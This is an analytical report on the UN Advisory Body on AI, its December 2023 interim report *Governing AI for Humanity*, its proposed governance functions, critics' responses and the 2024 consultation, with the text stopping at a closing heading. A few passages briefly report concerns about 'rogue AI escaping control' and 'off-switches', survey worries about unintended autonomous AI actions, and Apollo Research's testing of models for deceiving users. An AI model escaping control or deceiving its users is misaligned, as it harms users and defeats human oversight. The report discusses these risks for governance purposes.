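# The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and its interim report of December 2023

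## Why the Advisory Body was created, who sat on it and what it could do

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) on 26 October 2023 to recommend how countries could govern AI together. Governments did not have to follow its advice. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society (charities, campaign groups and other non-profit organisations). They wrote two reports, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The interim report came out on 21 December 2023 and the final report on 19 September 2024.

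That limit comes from the way the UN divides its powers. The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and can appoint advisers and publish proposals on his own authority. Only the UN's 193 member states can create a new UN agency or agree a treaty. An advisory body was therefore close to the most that Guterres could set up by himself, and anything stronger would need the consent of governments.

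Several other UN initiatives and bodies come up in this history. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims on matters such as poverty, health and climate that member states have promised to reach by 2030. The Global Digital Compact was still a plan in 2023. In a policy brief that year, the United Nations proposed it as a set of shared principles and actions for the digital world, which member states would negotiate before a Summit of the Future in September 2024. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and watches for breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments.

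### From the 2020 Roadmap to the launch

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Roadmap, gives the body three aims: to build countries' capacity to develop and use AI, to bring under-represented countries and groups into global discussions, and to use AI to advance the SDGs. None of these concerned a new agency. Unlike the body Guterres later appointed, the planned board would have given its seats to organisations. CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body* lists member states, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, noted that the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy was coordinating the follow-up, but Guterres didn't appoint anyone for three years.

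By then ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government. At a press conference on 12 June 2023, Guterres pointed to scientists who had ranked the danger of AI with that of nuclear war (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023). He then said that he favoured an AI agency along the lines of the IAEA. A month earlier, OpenAI had argued that such a body could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power, according to a Reuters story published by The New Arab as *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. Guterres acknowledged that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". He could, however, appoint advisers, and Fortune (2023) reported that he meant to do so in September.

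Five weeks later, on 18 July, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three models: the IAEA, the IPCC and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, the IPCC reviews climate science and the aviation body sets technical standards for air travel, so a government might accept one model for AI while refusing another. Guterres also said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace, which is a reason to doubt the nuclear comparison. He did not choose among the models, but said that as "a first step" he was convening an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year.

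Guterres's prepared remarks at the launch on 26 October no longer mentioned the agency. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he asked the new body for preliminary recommendations in three areas: international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and the use of AI to speed up progress on the SDGs. The recommendations would feed into the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. The request about the SDGs came directly from the 2020 Roadmap, while the one about governance came from the events of 2023.

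### The terms of reference

The Advisory Body reprinted its one-page instructions as an annex to its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The members were to serve for an initial year, which Guterres could extend, and to consult widely. They had to give him and the member states a first report by 31 December 2023, with "a high-level analysis of options" for international governance, and a second by 31 August 2024 that took account of reactions to the first. Under the instructions, the second report "may" set out in detail what a new international agency for AI should do, what form it should take and how soon it could be set up, which left the members free to recommend an agency, something smaller or neither. In the interim report they deferred that choice and set out seven functions for international governance without saying who should perform them.

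Other clauses weighed against a strong agency. The members had to avoid duplicating the work of existing forums, and to respect the UN's existing structures and the "prerogatives" of countries, regions and industry in governing AI. An AI counterpart to the IAEA would probably limit some of those prerogatives. The inclusion of industry is notable because the interim report later criticised the concentration of AI in a small number of companies.

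The Advisory Body received no money from the UN's regular budget. Its terms of reference provided for a small, donor-funded secretariat in the technology envoy's office. *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a Digital Cooperation Fund project document of November 2023, requested $357,581 for twelve months on behalf of the envoy's office and two other UN bodies, with about 70% of it for travel. The document rates money from "sources not aligned with UN values" as the most serious risk, to be managed by vetting unfamiliar donors.

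### Who the members were

The UN invited nominations from the public, including self-nominations, until 31 August 2023. Member states could also nominate candidates. The UN's web page for the call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for "leading, relevant expertise" and promised a balance of regions, sexes, ages and disciplines. The Advisory Body's slide presentation *Governing AI for Humanity*, which has the same title as its reports, lists more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. A later UN web page, *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, gives a figure of over 2,000 nominations. The second figure may be higher because several people could nominate the same candidate.

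Guterres formally chose the members, but a senior UN official told reporters that his technology envoy's office made the selection in practice, with advice from other UN organisations such as UNESCO (Henshall, 2023, *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*). The UN's human rights office helped to run the process. The United Nations had announced "up to 32 experts" on an early page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, but the body ended up with 38 members and a member secretary, Amandeep Singh Gill, who was also the technology envoy. Twenty of the 39 were women. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google and its parent company Alphabet.

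The table groups the 38 members other than Gill by their main post. The count is the author's own, based on the list the UN issued at the launch, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

| Main post | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 15 | Wendy Hall (University of Southampton), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Seydina Moussa Ndiaye (Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University, Senegal) |
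| Government, parliament or court | 9 | Omar Al Olama (the UAE's minister of state for AI), Haksoo Ko (chairman of South Korea's privacy regulator) |
| Company or other enterprise | 7 | Mira Murati (chief technology officer of OpenAI), Natasha Crampton (Microsoft), Hiroaki Kitano (Sony) |
| Civil society or philanthropy | 6 | Nighat Dad (Digital Rights Foundation, Pakistan), Abeba Birhane (Mozilla Foundation) |
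| Independent | 1 | Rahaf Harfoush (digital anthropologist) |

Some of these placements are debatable. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, listed here under government, sat in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council but also taught computer science. Ran Balicer, listed under enterprise, helped to run Israel's largest healthcare organisation. Some of the academics also had ties to government. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo was a member of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, and Anna Abramova of the Moscow State Institute of International Relations was a member of Russia's commission for UNESCO, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

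By region, the same list gives twelve members each from Europe and Asia, six from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from North America and one from Oceania. This looks like a fair spread for a UN body that wanted to bring in poorer countries, but the countries listed appear to be nationalities, which don't reliably show where members worked. Manyika of Google is listed as Zimbabwean, Murati of OpenAI as Albanian, Crampton of Microsoft as a New Zealander and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University as Dutch. Counting these four by employer raises the United States from three members to seven. Africa drops from six to four without Manyika and Birhane, an Ethiopian who worked for Mozilla and taught in Dublin.

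### Eight weeks of work

The members first met online on 27 October, the day after the launch, and published their interim report eight weeks after Guterres introduced them. They split into five working groups, on opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges, interoperability (how different countries' AI rules can work together without being identical), alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. The groups held more than 40 meetings in that time, or about one a week for each group. Ten themes, including human rights, gender and open-source AI, applied to the work of all five.

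Before the launch, the UN called for papers of about 2,000 words on the main issues in global AI governance, the efforts already under way and possible models for institutions. The call closed on 30 September, nearly four weeks before the launch, and a planning committee was to read the papers and use them as background. Up to $63,317 from the Digital Cooperation Fund went to the envoy's office for support in drafting the interim report, including consultants to do research. Up to $264,263 more was for bringing the members to UN headquarters in New York on 7 and 8 December. This was their only meeting in person before the interim report, and it ended thirteen days before publication.

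A timetable like this favours whoever prepares the papers, because thirty-nine people with other jobs can correct a draft and argue over its main points in eight weeks but can hardly produce much original analysis. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN human rights expert, wrote in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024) that the work "was obviously done quickly", with Gill pushing it forward, and advised readers to treat the wording as a starting point.

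### How independent the members were

Guterres promised that the group would work independently. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, an article about a later UN panel, distinguishes between independence from industry and independence from states. For both, the Advisory Body relied on the single rule that members served "in their personal capacity" and did not represent their employers.

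Because members served in a personal capacity, a minister could support a proposal without committing a government to it, and no employer could claim a seat as its own. Artigas left her post in the Spanish government during the Advisory Body's term, and Nazneen Rajani left the AI company Hugging Face to found another; both stayed on as members. But a member's salary, shares or political prospects could still influence their advice. Al Olama advised on the governance of AI while he was in charge of it in the UAE, and Murati was a senior executive of a company that any serious AI agency would presumably oversee. The terms of reference did not require members to declare their financial interests or to stand aside from particular topics.

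The company executives drew attention at once, and Gizmodo ran the headline *UN Asks Google, Microsoft to Help It Figure Out How Risky AI Is*. When reporters raised conflicts of interest on the eve of the launch, the UN official whom Henshall quoted replied that "impartiality will come about organically" from bringing various interests together. This is a reasonable answer where members' interests oppose one another, as those of Microsoft and a digital rights campaigner might on corporate liability. It is weaker where their resources are unequal, since a lecturer in Senegal does not have a policy staff like Google's. There is also a case for including the executives, because much of the knowledge about the most advanced systems is held inside their companies, and advice that ignored it would be easy to dismiss.

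It is hard to establish from outside whether the members from companies influenced the text. Kaye was puzzled that the interim report treated concentrated power as a central problem but never raised competition law, the usual remedy for it. The omission could reflect corporate influence, but haste would explain it about as well, and academics and public officials outnumbered the members from companies by more than three to one.

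Nine members held public office, but none was a serving official of the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced AI companies. This somewhat limited the effect of the two governments' rivalry on the body's discussions. It also meant that the governments whose consent would matter most to a new agency had no official who had helped design the proposals.

The interim report describes the members' agreement as "a majority consensus" and adds that nobody had to endorse every point. It claims "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is probably a mistake for "unanimous". Under this rule no single company or official could block the report, whereas in ordinary UN diplomacy a few governments can hold up a text. The funding request had listed a failure to reach timely consensus among the risks. However, readers cannot tell from the interim report which points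 were in dispute, how large the majority was or who stood outside it. Murati's name in the list of members is therefore no evidence that she, let alone OpenAI, supported any particular proposal.

The Advisory Body's arrangements were weakest on independence from the UN Secretariat. Gill's office selected the members, housed their secretariat, sought the money and had to clear all communications about their work, and Gill was also a member. Fiona Alexander, a former official of the US Department of Commerce, centred her criticism on this in CEPA's *UN Attempts AI Power Grab* in mid-2024. She acknowledged the specialists on the Advisory Body, but wrote that its speed had left observers wondering whether it was "simply a fig leaf for UN New York staff aspirations". Her view has some support in the funding request, whose stated objective was to "cement the Advisory Body's role as a key global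 convenor on AI governance". However, officials do write such sentences to win grants, and Alexander was herself arguing that the UN's headquarters should stay out of digital policy. The UN has presented the same speed as a merit, describing the Advisory Body as "agile" for delivering an interim report in under two months. The members did not choose that pace, since Guterres had announced the end-of-year deadline in July, three months before he appointed them.

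## The interim report's case for global governance and its seven functions

AI affects every country, but in 2023 it had no rules or institutions in which every country took part. The UN AI Advisory Body called this a "global governance deficit". In its interim report, it argued that the UN should help close the deficit and proposed principles and tasks for doing so.

### The argument for a UN role

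The members give their reasons in several parts of the interim report. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI crosses borders. Companies build, sell and run AI systems in many countries at once, while most laws stop at a country's border.
2. A small number of companies in an even smaller number of countries control AI and collect most of the benefits, while the harms spread unevenly across the world.
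3. Existing rules are partial. Governments use similar words, such as fairness and transparency, but apply them differently, and in many countries AI governance "can amount to self-policing" by the companies.
4. The UN has universal membership, and its members have already agreed to the UN Charter and to norms on human rights.
5. The world therefore needs a global framework for AI in which the UN has a role.

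The third premise is the easiest to accept, but it supports only more rules, which each country could pass on its own. The members needed the first premise to show that national laws would not be enough.

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, defended a strong version of the case for global governance. Ian Bremmer sat on the Advisory Body, and Mustafa Suleyman then ran Inflection AI. They argued that anyone can copy an AI model cheaply, so a dangerous model could escape if even one country defected from an agreement. If they are right, an agreement among a few rich countries would leave out too many others.

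Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, took the opposite view in *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor* (2024). She described AI as a set of programming techniques and digital services, for which the people who sell and use them are responsible. Governments can already block services that break their laws, and she valued differences between countries' laws as a source of resilience and new ideas. She wanted the UN to separate the few matters that require near-global agreement, such as a wealth tax, from those where cooperation merely helps, such as technical standards for transparency.

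Her objection is strong for a service that a company runs on its own computers, since a government can fine the company or cut off access. It is weaker for a model that people can download and copy, or for a cyberattack launched from another country. The first premise is therefore sound for some risks, but the members applied it to all of AI.

The second premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because if a few countries are home to the companies that build the most powerful systems, those countries could control much of the danger without the rest of the world. They could not, however, represent everyone else. As Kaye pointed out, Western and Chinese rules may protect the people and interests of the countries that write them, but they do not address the effects on people elsewhere.

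In *Governing AI for Humanity: Thoughts on the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), the trade economist Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås called it premature for the interim report to state as fact that the benefits of AI go largely to a handful of countries, companies and individuals. She cited early research in which the least experienced workers gained the most from AI tools. However, this evidence concerns the benefits of using AI, and control over AI can stay concentrated even when its use is widespread.

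The case for the UN in particular thus rests mainly on fairness. People in countries without large AI companies have to live with the technology, and the UN is the obvious place for all their governments to have a seat. That is a good reason to give the UN a part in setting norms and sharing benefits, but a weaker reason to expect it to restrain powerful companies and governments. Kaye doubted that the UN could easily restrain them while crises divided its political bodies and important institutions lacked money.

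### Risk, and who is vulnerable to it

The members looked at several sources of risk, including technical faults, deliberate misuse and people trusting machines too much. But they called a complete list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too quickly. They preferred to ask who or what could be harmed, and listed six categories: individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems and other large systems (such as finance), and values and norms.

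The interim report lists predictive policing, for example, under risks to individuals, as a threat to the presumption of innocence. Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Autonomous weapons appear twice, as a danger to individual lives and to international security. Sorting risks this way draws attention to people who never chose to use AI, and the categories still apply when new products appear.

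It also doesn't show how likely each harm is, how severe it would be or how it would come about, all of which a regulator would want to know. Alessandro Mauro made a similar complaint from a professional risk manager's point of view in *Coming Up Short* (2024). He wanted a structured taxonomy of the sources of risk, and noted that the members had not used existing guidelines such as ISO 31000, under which an organisation identifies, analyses and evaluates a risk before choosing a response. The members did describe their categories as a first attempt, which they would develop into a framework for assessing risk.

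The interim report says little about uncontrollable AI. The members note concern that it "could pose an existential threat to humanity" and add that people disagree over whether and how to assess this. Later they write that they cannot rule out "rogue AI escaping control". Their six categories don't include it, and the only specific remedy they name is "off-switches", in a table. They are much firmer on autonomous weapons, writing that machines that target and harm people on their own cross a "red line". One of the members, Jaan Tallinn, specialises in existential risk, so the brevity was more likely a compromise than an oversight.

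Kaye welcomed the emphasis on present harms. Bryson wanted the sentence about rogue AI to say that systems had arguably escaped control before, in stock-market "flash crashes" and airline pricing errors, and that people had quickly fixed the problems. But those failures involved programs with narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence of what more capable systems might do.

### The five principles

The members proposed five principles for any new institution. AI governance should include and benefit everyone. It should serve the public interest. It should develop alongside rules for data, including "data commons", or shared collections of data for public use. It should be universal and connect new and existing institutions in a network with companies and civil society. Finally, it should be based on the UN Charter, international human rights law and commitments such as the SDGs. Global Partners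 Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) noted that the Advisory Body kept the same principles in its final report.

Most governments could sign up to these principles without changing anything they do. The principle on data, for instance, calls for protecting personal data while "actively facilitating" its use. Kaye asked what a regulator should do when the two conflict, and found no answer in the text.

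### Form follows function

The members next had to turn the principles into tasks. They followed an approach they called "form follows function", agreeing on the tasks first and leaving the choice of institutions until later.

The members began by looking at how existing bodies work. They named eleven, including the IAEA, the IPCC, the International Labour Organization and SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. They concluded that AI had too many uses and interested parties for an exact copy of any of these to work, but that each could offer lessons.

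The advisory body also looked for gaps by comparing nine current AI initiatives, including the EU AI Act, China's interim measures on AI services, the US executive order on AI and the British AI Safety Summit. The interim report does not include the results, so readers cannot see which gap led to which function.

Two non-profit groups, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, noticed a similar omission. *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024) criticizes the members for listing model institutions without evaluating how well they worked or how they affected human rights. The paper examines 17 possible models, one of which was still only a proposal.

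Leaving the institutions open made agreement easier for a group of 39 people with eight weeks, since members who disagreed about a new agency could still agree that someone should track AI incidents. But what a task involves can depend on which institution performs it. A voluntary network, for example, can collect accident reports but can't send inspectors into a company. Estimates of how long a function would take to set up are also of little use when nobody has said who would set it up.

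The members were not entirely neutral about institutional form either. Under the fourth principle, they wrote that new coordinating and supervisory functions were required and should go to "a new organizational structure". This is hard to reconcile with their statement that they were not yet proposing any single model. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* praised the interim report's networked approach but objected when a later draft gave the UN Secretariat a broad role above the network. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* reported that the Advisory Body ultimately recommended no agency for the time being.

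### The seven functions

The interim report divides the work into seven functions and, in its Table 1, into 15 narrower subfunctions. The table below matches the subfunctions to the functions, following the report's text.

| Function | Subfunctions | Estimated time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the direction and effects of AI | Scientific assessment; horizon scanning; risk classification | 6–12 months |
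| 2. Make countries' rules work together and ground them in international norms | Inclusive participation; convening and learning; coordination; policy harmonisation | 6–24 months |
| 3. Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk management | Standard setting | 12–24 months |
| 4. Help people to develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | Access to benefits; capacity building; standard setting | 12–24 months |
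| 5. Share data, computing power and talent for the SDGs | Joint research and development | 12–24 months |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response | Enforcement; stabilisation and response | Over 36 months |
| 7. Compliance and accountability based on norms | Norm elaboration; monitoring and verification | 24–36 months for norms, over 36 for monitoring |

Function 1 is a regular expert assessment of AI, partly modelled on the IPCC.

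Function 2 would create a Global AI Governance Framework for the UN to endorse. A coordinating body could spread good practice, such as checking an AI system's effects on human rights before releasing it, and help governments learn from one another. The members thought this might need an international agreement. Bryson replied that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics already served this purpose.

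Function 3 concerns technical and social standards. One suggestion was to link the new national AI safety institutes, which test advanced systems, so that they would not develop competing methods. Another was to measure how much electricity and water AI consumes. Canales and colleagues thought that Function 3 partly repeated Functions 1 and 2, since it includes assessing risk and coordinating rules.

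Function 4 covers the rules and services that a small company needs to test and sell an AI product abroad, including common ways to label and exchange data, clear rules on legal liability and a means of settling disputes. It would also help governments use AI responsibly, especially in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

Function 5 would provide the resources themselves, including computers and datasets that researchers and social enterprises could share, somewhat as physicists from many countries share the CERN laboratory near Geneva. The members imagined a "distributed-CERN" spread over several regions. Canales and colleagues called Functions 4 and 5 "two sides of the same coin" and said they belonged together. They also recommended studying Gavi, the vaccine alliance, because it had managed to negotiate with powerful drug companies.

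### Hardness, and the case of Function 6

A diagram in the interim report ranks the functions by "institutional hardness", from Function 1 at the bottom to Function 7 at the top. The members did not define the term, but Kaye interpreted it as a scale from soft law to hard law, or from assessment and monitoring to compliance.

Table 1 sorts the 15 subfunctions differently, into three categories: three under "research and analysis", three under "enabling" and nine under "governing". It also estimates how long each would take to set up. Six would take 6–12 months, five 12–24 months, one (the negotiation of norms) 24–36 months, and the last three more than 36 months. These estimates rise roughly in line with the ranking, but Function 6 is an exception.

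If attackers used a widely available AI model to break into a power grid's control systems, the affected country would report the incident to an international body under Function 6. That body would warn other countries and help coordinate a response. The members drew on the World Health Organization's disease surveillance and the IAEA's practice of mutual reassurance, in which countries show one another that their nuclear sites are safe and secure, as precedents for such reporting.

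In the text, however, the members match this function to two subfunctions, "enforcement" and "stabilization and response", which would both take over three years to set up. A country might have to wait that long for a channel to report a cyberattack, while regular meetings on AI policy could start within a year.

The label "enforcement" is confusing, partly because Table 1 uses it for mutual reassurance, information sharing, dispute settlement and liability, none of which is obviously a penalty. The first two fit Function 6 well. "Monitoring and verification" also sounds like part of Function 6, but it belongs to Function 7 and means checking that AI complies with international law. The long time estimate for "enforcement" probably reflects its hardest parts, since governments could agree to exchange warnings well before they agreed on who should pay for damage.

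The hardness scale is inconsistent. If it measures obligation, Function 5 should not rank above Function 3, because sharing computers binds countries no more than agreeing on standards does. The diagram also labels Function 6 "reporting and peer review", which is much softer than enforcement. If the scale measures difficulty, negotiating norms under Function 7 should rank below everything in Function 6, because Table 1 gives it a shorter timeframe.

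To fix this, Canales and colleagues sensibly proposed setting up monitoring first, with the help of Function 1, and leaving emergency response and accountability until the wider framework was in place. They also warned against copying the IAEA, which both promotes and polices nuclear energy, and which they faulted for responding slowly to the Fukushima disaster. They preferred the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization during the COVID-19 pandemic.

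The members also offered a "techno-prudential" model for Function 6. It borrows from macro-prudential regulation, through which central banks and other authorities try to protect the whole financial system, not just individual banks. Eurasia Group, Bremmer's consulting firm, has described the AI version as finding and reducing risks to global stability before they occur, without stifling innovation. Bryson asked the Advisory Body to delete the paragraph on this approach. The analogy explains the aim, but the interim report does not specify what would correspond to a bank's capital reserves, or who would have a central bank's authority to require them.

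### Whether the rules should be binding

Function 7 raises the question of binding rules, and the interim report is ambiguous about whether they are needed. The members write in paragraph 49 that self-regulation is not enough and that "binding norms enforced by member states consistently are needed", but in paragraph 73 they say only that they "cannot rule out" a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level.

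The two statements could both be true if paragraph 49 refers to national laws that each government enforces at home and paragraph 73 refers to a treaty or other international rules. But 193 governments are unlikely to enforce similar rules "consistently" without some agreement among them. The interim report does not say what would produce that consistency if no treaty did.

Function 7 is titled "Compliance and accountability based on norms" in the interim report, and Canales and colleagues reproduce that wording. The title leaves open whether the norms would be binding. The press release for the launch, however, listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023). Journalists who relied on the release would have thought the proposal was firmer than it is in the report.

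The members describe mostly mild measures under Function 7. Countries could report on their own conduct, as they do in the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine one another's human rights records. Global forums could help settle disputes, as the World Trade Organization does. The members added that the UN should not try to be "the sole arbiter of AI governance", and mentioned a regional treaty then under negotiation, the Council of Europe's AI convention. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have endorsed it, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

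### Kaye's criticisms

Kaye judged the interim report against its own diagnosis that too few companies and countries hold too much power over AI. He praised much of it but thought several of its remedies did not fit the problem.

Kaye's first complaint was about vague language. Besides "hardness", he questioned the call for "universal buy-in by different member states and stakeholders", which could mean all of them or only a majority. He accepted that an interim report can leave some terms open, but this one was too important to leave for later, because requiring every member state to agree would give each government a veto.

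He was also puzzled by the emphasis on interoperability, and asked why countries should make their rules work together if the problem is concentrated power. Large companies would gain from predictable rules, while a country with its own approach to privacy might prefer to keep it. Nordås wrote that people seem to propose interoperability whenever countries cannot agree, and asked what it would mean in practice.

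The best reply comes from Function 4. Compatible rules could help small companies more than large ones, because a company like Google can pay lawyers to study the rules of every country where it operates, while a new company in Nairobi cannot. The members also wanted to leave room for different national approaches, so they were not asking for identical laws. Still, whether this reply holds depends on who writes the common rules. Bryson warned that oversized companies were pushing for a global jurisdiction like the one where they had grown so powerful, and the interim report contains no safeguard against that.

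The omission of competition law, which governments use to break up monopolies or block mergers, is harder to defend, since the members list "competitive markets" among the goals of governance and "power concentration" among the risks. They proposed that the UN help countries coordinate their rules on AI, even though national and regional authorities enforce most of those rules and the UN can't. They could have proposed the same for competition law, which those authorities also enforce.

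Kaye called it "glaring" that the interim report never refers to the UN human rights office, although one of its five principles rests on human rights law. The members did cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Universal Periodic Review, and they did not have to assign tasks to particular institutions at this stage. But under Function 2 they named UNESCO and the ITU as bodies to build on, and the human rights office had at least as strong a claim to be named. Canales and colleagues recommended that any new mechanism for aligning countries' rules start from that office's existing work, including its B-Tech project on technology companies.

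## What the 2024 consultation found and what the final report kept

The Advisory Body spent the first half of 2024 consulting governments, companies, campaigners and researchers about its interim report. In the final report, published that September, the members kept the softer functions the interim report had proposed, put off most of the harder ones and did not recommend creating an international AI agency.

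### Who took part

Anyone could comment through an online form until 31 March 2024. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Have your say on the future of AI regulation* wrote that the organisers kept accepting submissions after that date. More than 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent over 250 submissions.

The form was in English only. The organisers apologised for this in a notice of the call, citing "resource and time limitations" (eTrade for all, *Interim Report*). They also capped answers at 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words (Global Priorities Institute, *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*). Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group, had to split its text across several questions to fit the limit. The form was therefore easier to use for organisations with English-speaking policy staff than for a small group working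 in Arabic or French.

The members met in Geneva from 11 to 13 March and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May, according to slides by the UN AI Advisory Body. Between late March and late May they also held expert sessions, called "deep dives", on single subjects such as education, agriculture and gender, with more than 500 participants. They counted 18 sessions, but an annex to the final report lists 19.

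The UN (2024) said in a press release that the whole consultation involved over 50 engagements and more than 2,000 participants. The final report cites more than 40 engagements and lists 47. By the author's count, 24 of the 47 are labelled as European or North American, ten as "global", three as Latin American and two as African. Several were existing events such as Davos and the Mobile World Congress, which most people can attend only with an invitation or an expensive ticket. Governments had the easiest access, since the body's members briefed them at least three times and also met regional groups of states.

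### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

At the members' request, the technology envoy's office polled experts on AI risk from 13 to 25 May 2024 and received answers from 348 people in 68 countries. They rated their concern that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. The table gives the six harms that worried them most and the two that worried them least.

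| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality arising from control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
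| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, excluding weapons | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The office drew up the invitation list from its own contacts and those of the members, including people who had joined the deep dives. It then added experts suggested by early respondents and regional networks. It gave no response rate. The 78% who were worried about disinformation are therefore a share of the respondents, not an estimate for AI experts worldwide. People close to a UN body on governance may well worry more than others about harms that governments could address.

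The ranking of harms and some differences between groups are more informative than the percentages. Women rated every harm as more worrying than men did, with the widest gap on human rights violations (4.12 against 3.49 on a five-point scale). Respondents from outside the UN's Western group of countries worried more about unintended autonomous actions than those inside it. The UN AI Advisory Body concluded that any exercise to define shared risks needs people from all regions. That conclusion is reasonable, but the regional comparisons are rough because only 30 respondents came from Latin America and the Caribbean and 13 from Eastern Europe.

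The low score for autonomous actions covers only the next 18 months, so someone who expected AI systems to become dangerous in 2030 could still have reported little concern. Respondents also answered in May 2024, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were still mostly a prospect. One in six of the respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms named agents as a likely source of surprises by 2025.

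A second poll, on AI's benefits, closed on 21 August, ten days before the final report was due. Of its 121 respondents, 46% expected AI to have a major positive effect on the SDGs in richer countries within three years, but only 21% expected one in poorer countries.

### Six written responses

The written submissions differed on how much power international bodies should have. AlgorithmWatch's *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for "AI" hype* (2024) was among the most critical. The group, which campaigns on human rights from Berlin and Zurich, called the seven functions "shockingly under-ambitious" because six of them relied on observation, soft law or self-regulation. It accepted that a global treaty was not feasible at the time, but wanted the Advisory Body to analyse existing binding laws and explain how other countries could adopt similar ones.

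The advisory body listed 23 binding international instruments that may apply to AI, but the only new binding agreement it called for was a treaty on autonomous weapons. AlgorithmWatch had complained that talk of an "existential threat" distracted from present harms. The final report does concentrate on near-term risks, and it mentions extinction only briefly, as a fear that some people raised.

Two technology trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and WITSA, wanted much less than the interim report proposed. According to WITSA's summary of their joint filing, they opposed any new supervisory body and any rule forcing companies to open their models or disclose trade secrets. They also considered regulating AI to be well beyond the UN's role. They got what they wanted on the first two points, but this is weak evidence of lobbying power because many governments did not want an expensive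 new organisation either.

Derechos Digitales asked the members to delete every reference to legal interoperability. It feared that common rules would limit what governments could do at home and start a race to the bottom. It also wanted human rights impact assessments throughout the life of an AI system, and a moratorium on remote biometric recognition, such as facial recognition, in public places. The members kept interoperability as a goal and recommended neither the assessments nor the moratorium. However, they wrote that global governance of every aspect of AI was "impossible and undesirable", given how far countries' interests differ. They also met the group's request to explain why institutions such as CERN were relevant, with a two-page discussion of lessons from past institutions.

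The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, was more concerned about duplication. It compared the interim report's subfunctions with its own work. For example, it already had a database of AI policies from 70 jurisdictions, which it offered to extend to the remaining UN member states. It also asked the advisory body's members to define AI and suggested its own definition. They quoted that definition and named the OECD as a partner in several recommendations, but they did not accept that existing organisations were enough. They examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. This is probably their best argument for a UN forum, although a country that has not joined an agreement may not have wanted to.

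The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups, also doubted that the UN needed another body. In its May 2024 feedback, APC worried about bureaucracy and tight budgets, and suggested that existing bodies could take on much of the work if they coordinated better. The members' proposal for a small office with staff borrowed from other UN agencies largely met this concern. APC also wanted developers to halt risky work beyond a threshold set in advance. The members came closest to this in a footnote, where they suggested that governments and others might debate a ban on developing uncontrollable systems.

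Apollo Research's *Interim Report* (2024) contains the most specific proposal of the six. Apollo, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities such as deceiving their users, wanted a UN AI Observatory to improve the science of such tests, give national AI safety institutes a protected channel for sharing findings, and track harms, near misses and other incidents. The members did not recommend an observatory. They did describe the UN as a "safe harbour" for researchers, a phrase Apollo had also used, and proposed a register of standards for evaluating AI systems. Their proposal on incidents was much narrower than Apollo's. Governments could volunteer information about serious cases that had overwhelmed a state agency. This would leave out near misses, which might give other countries an early warning.

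### How the members summarised the feedback

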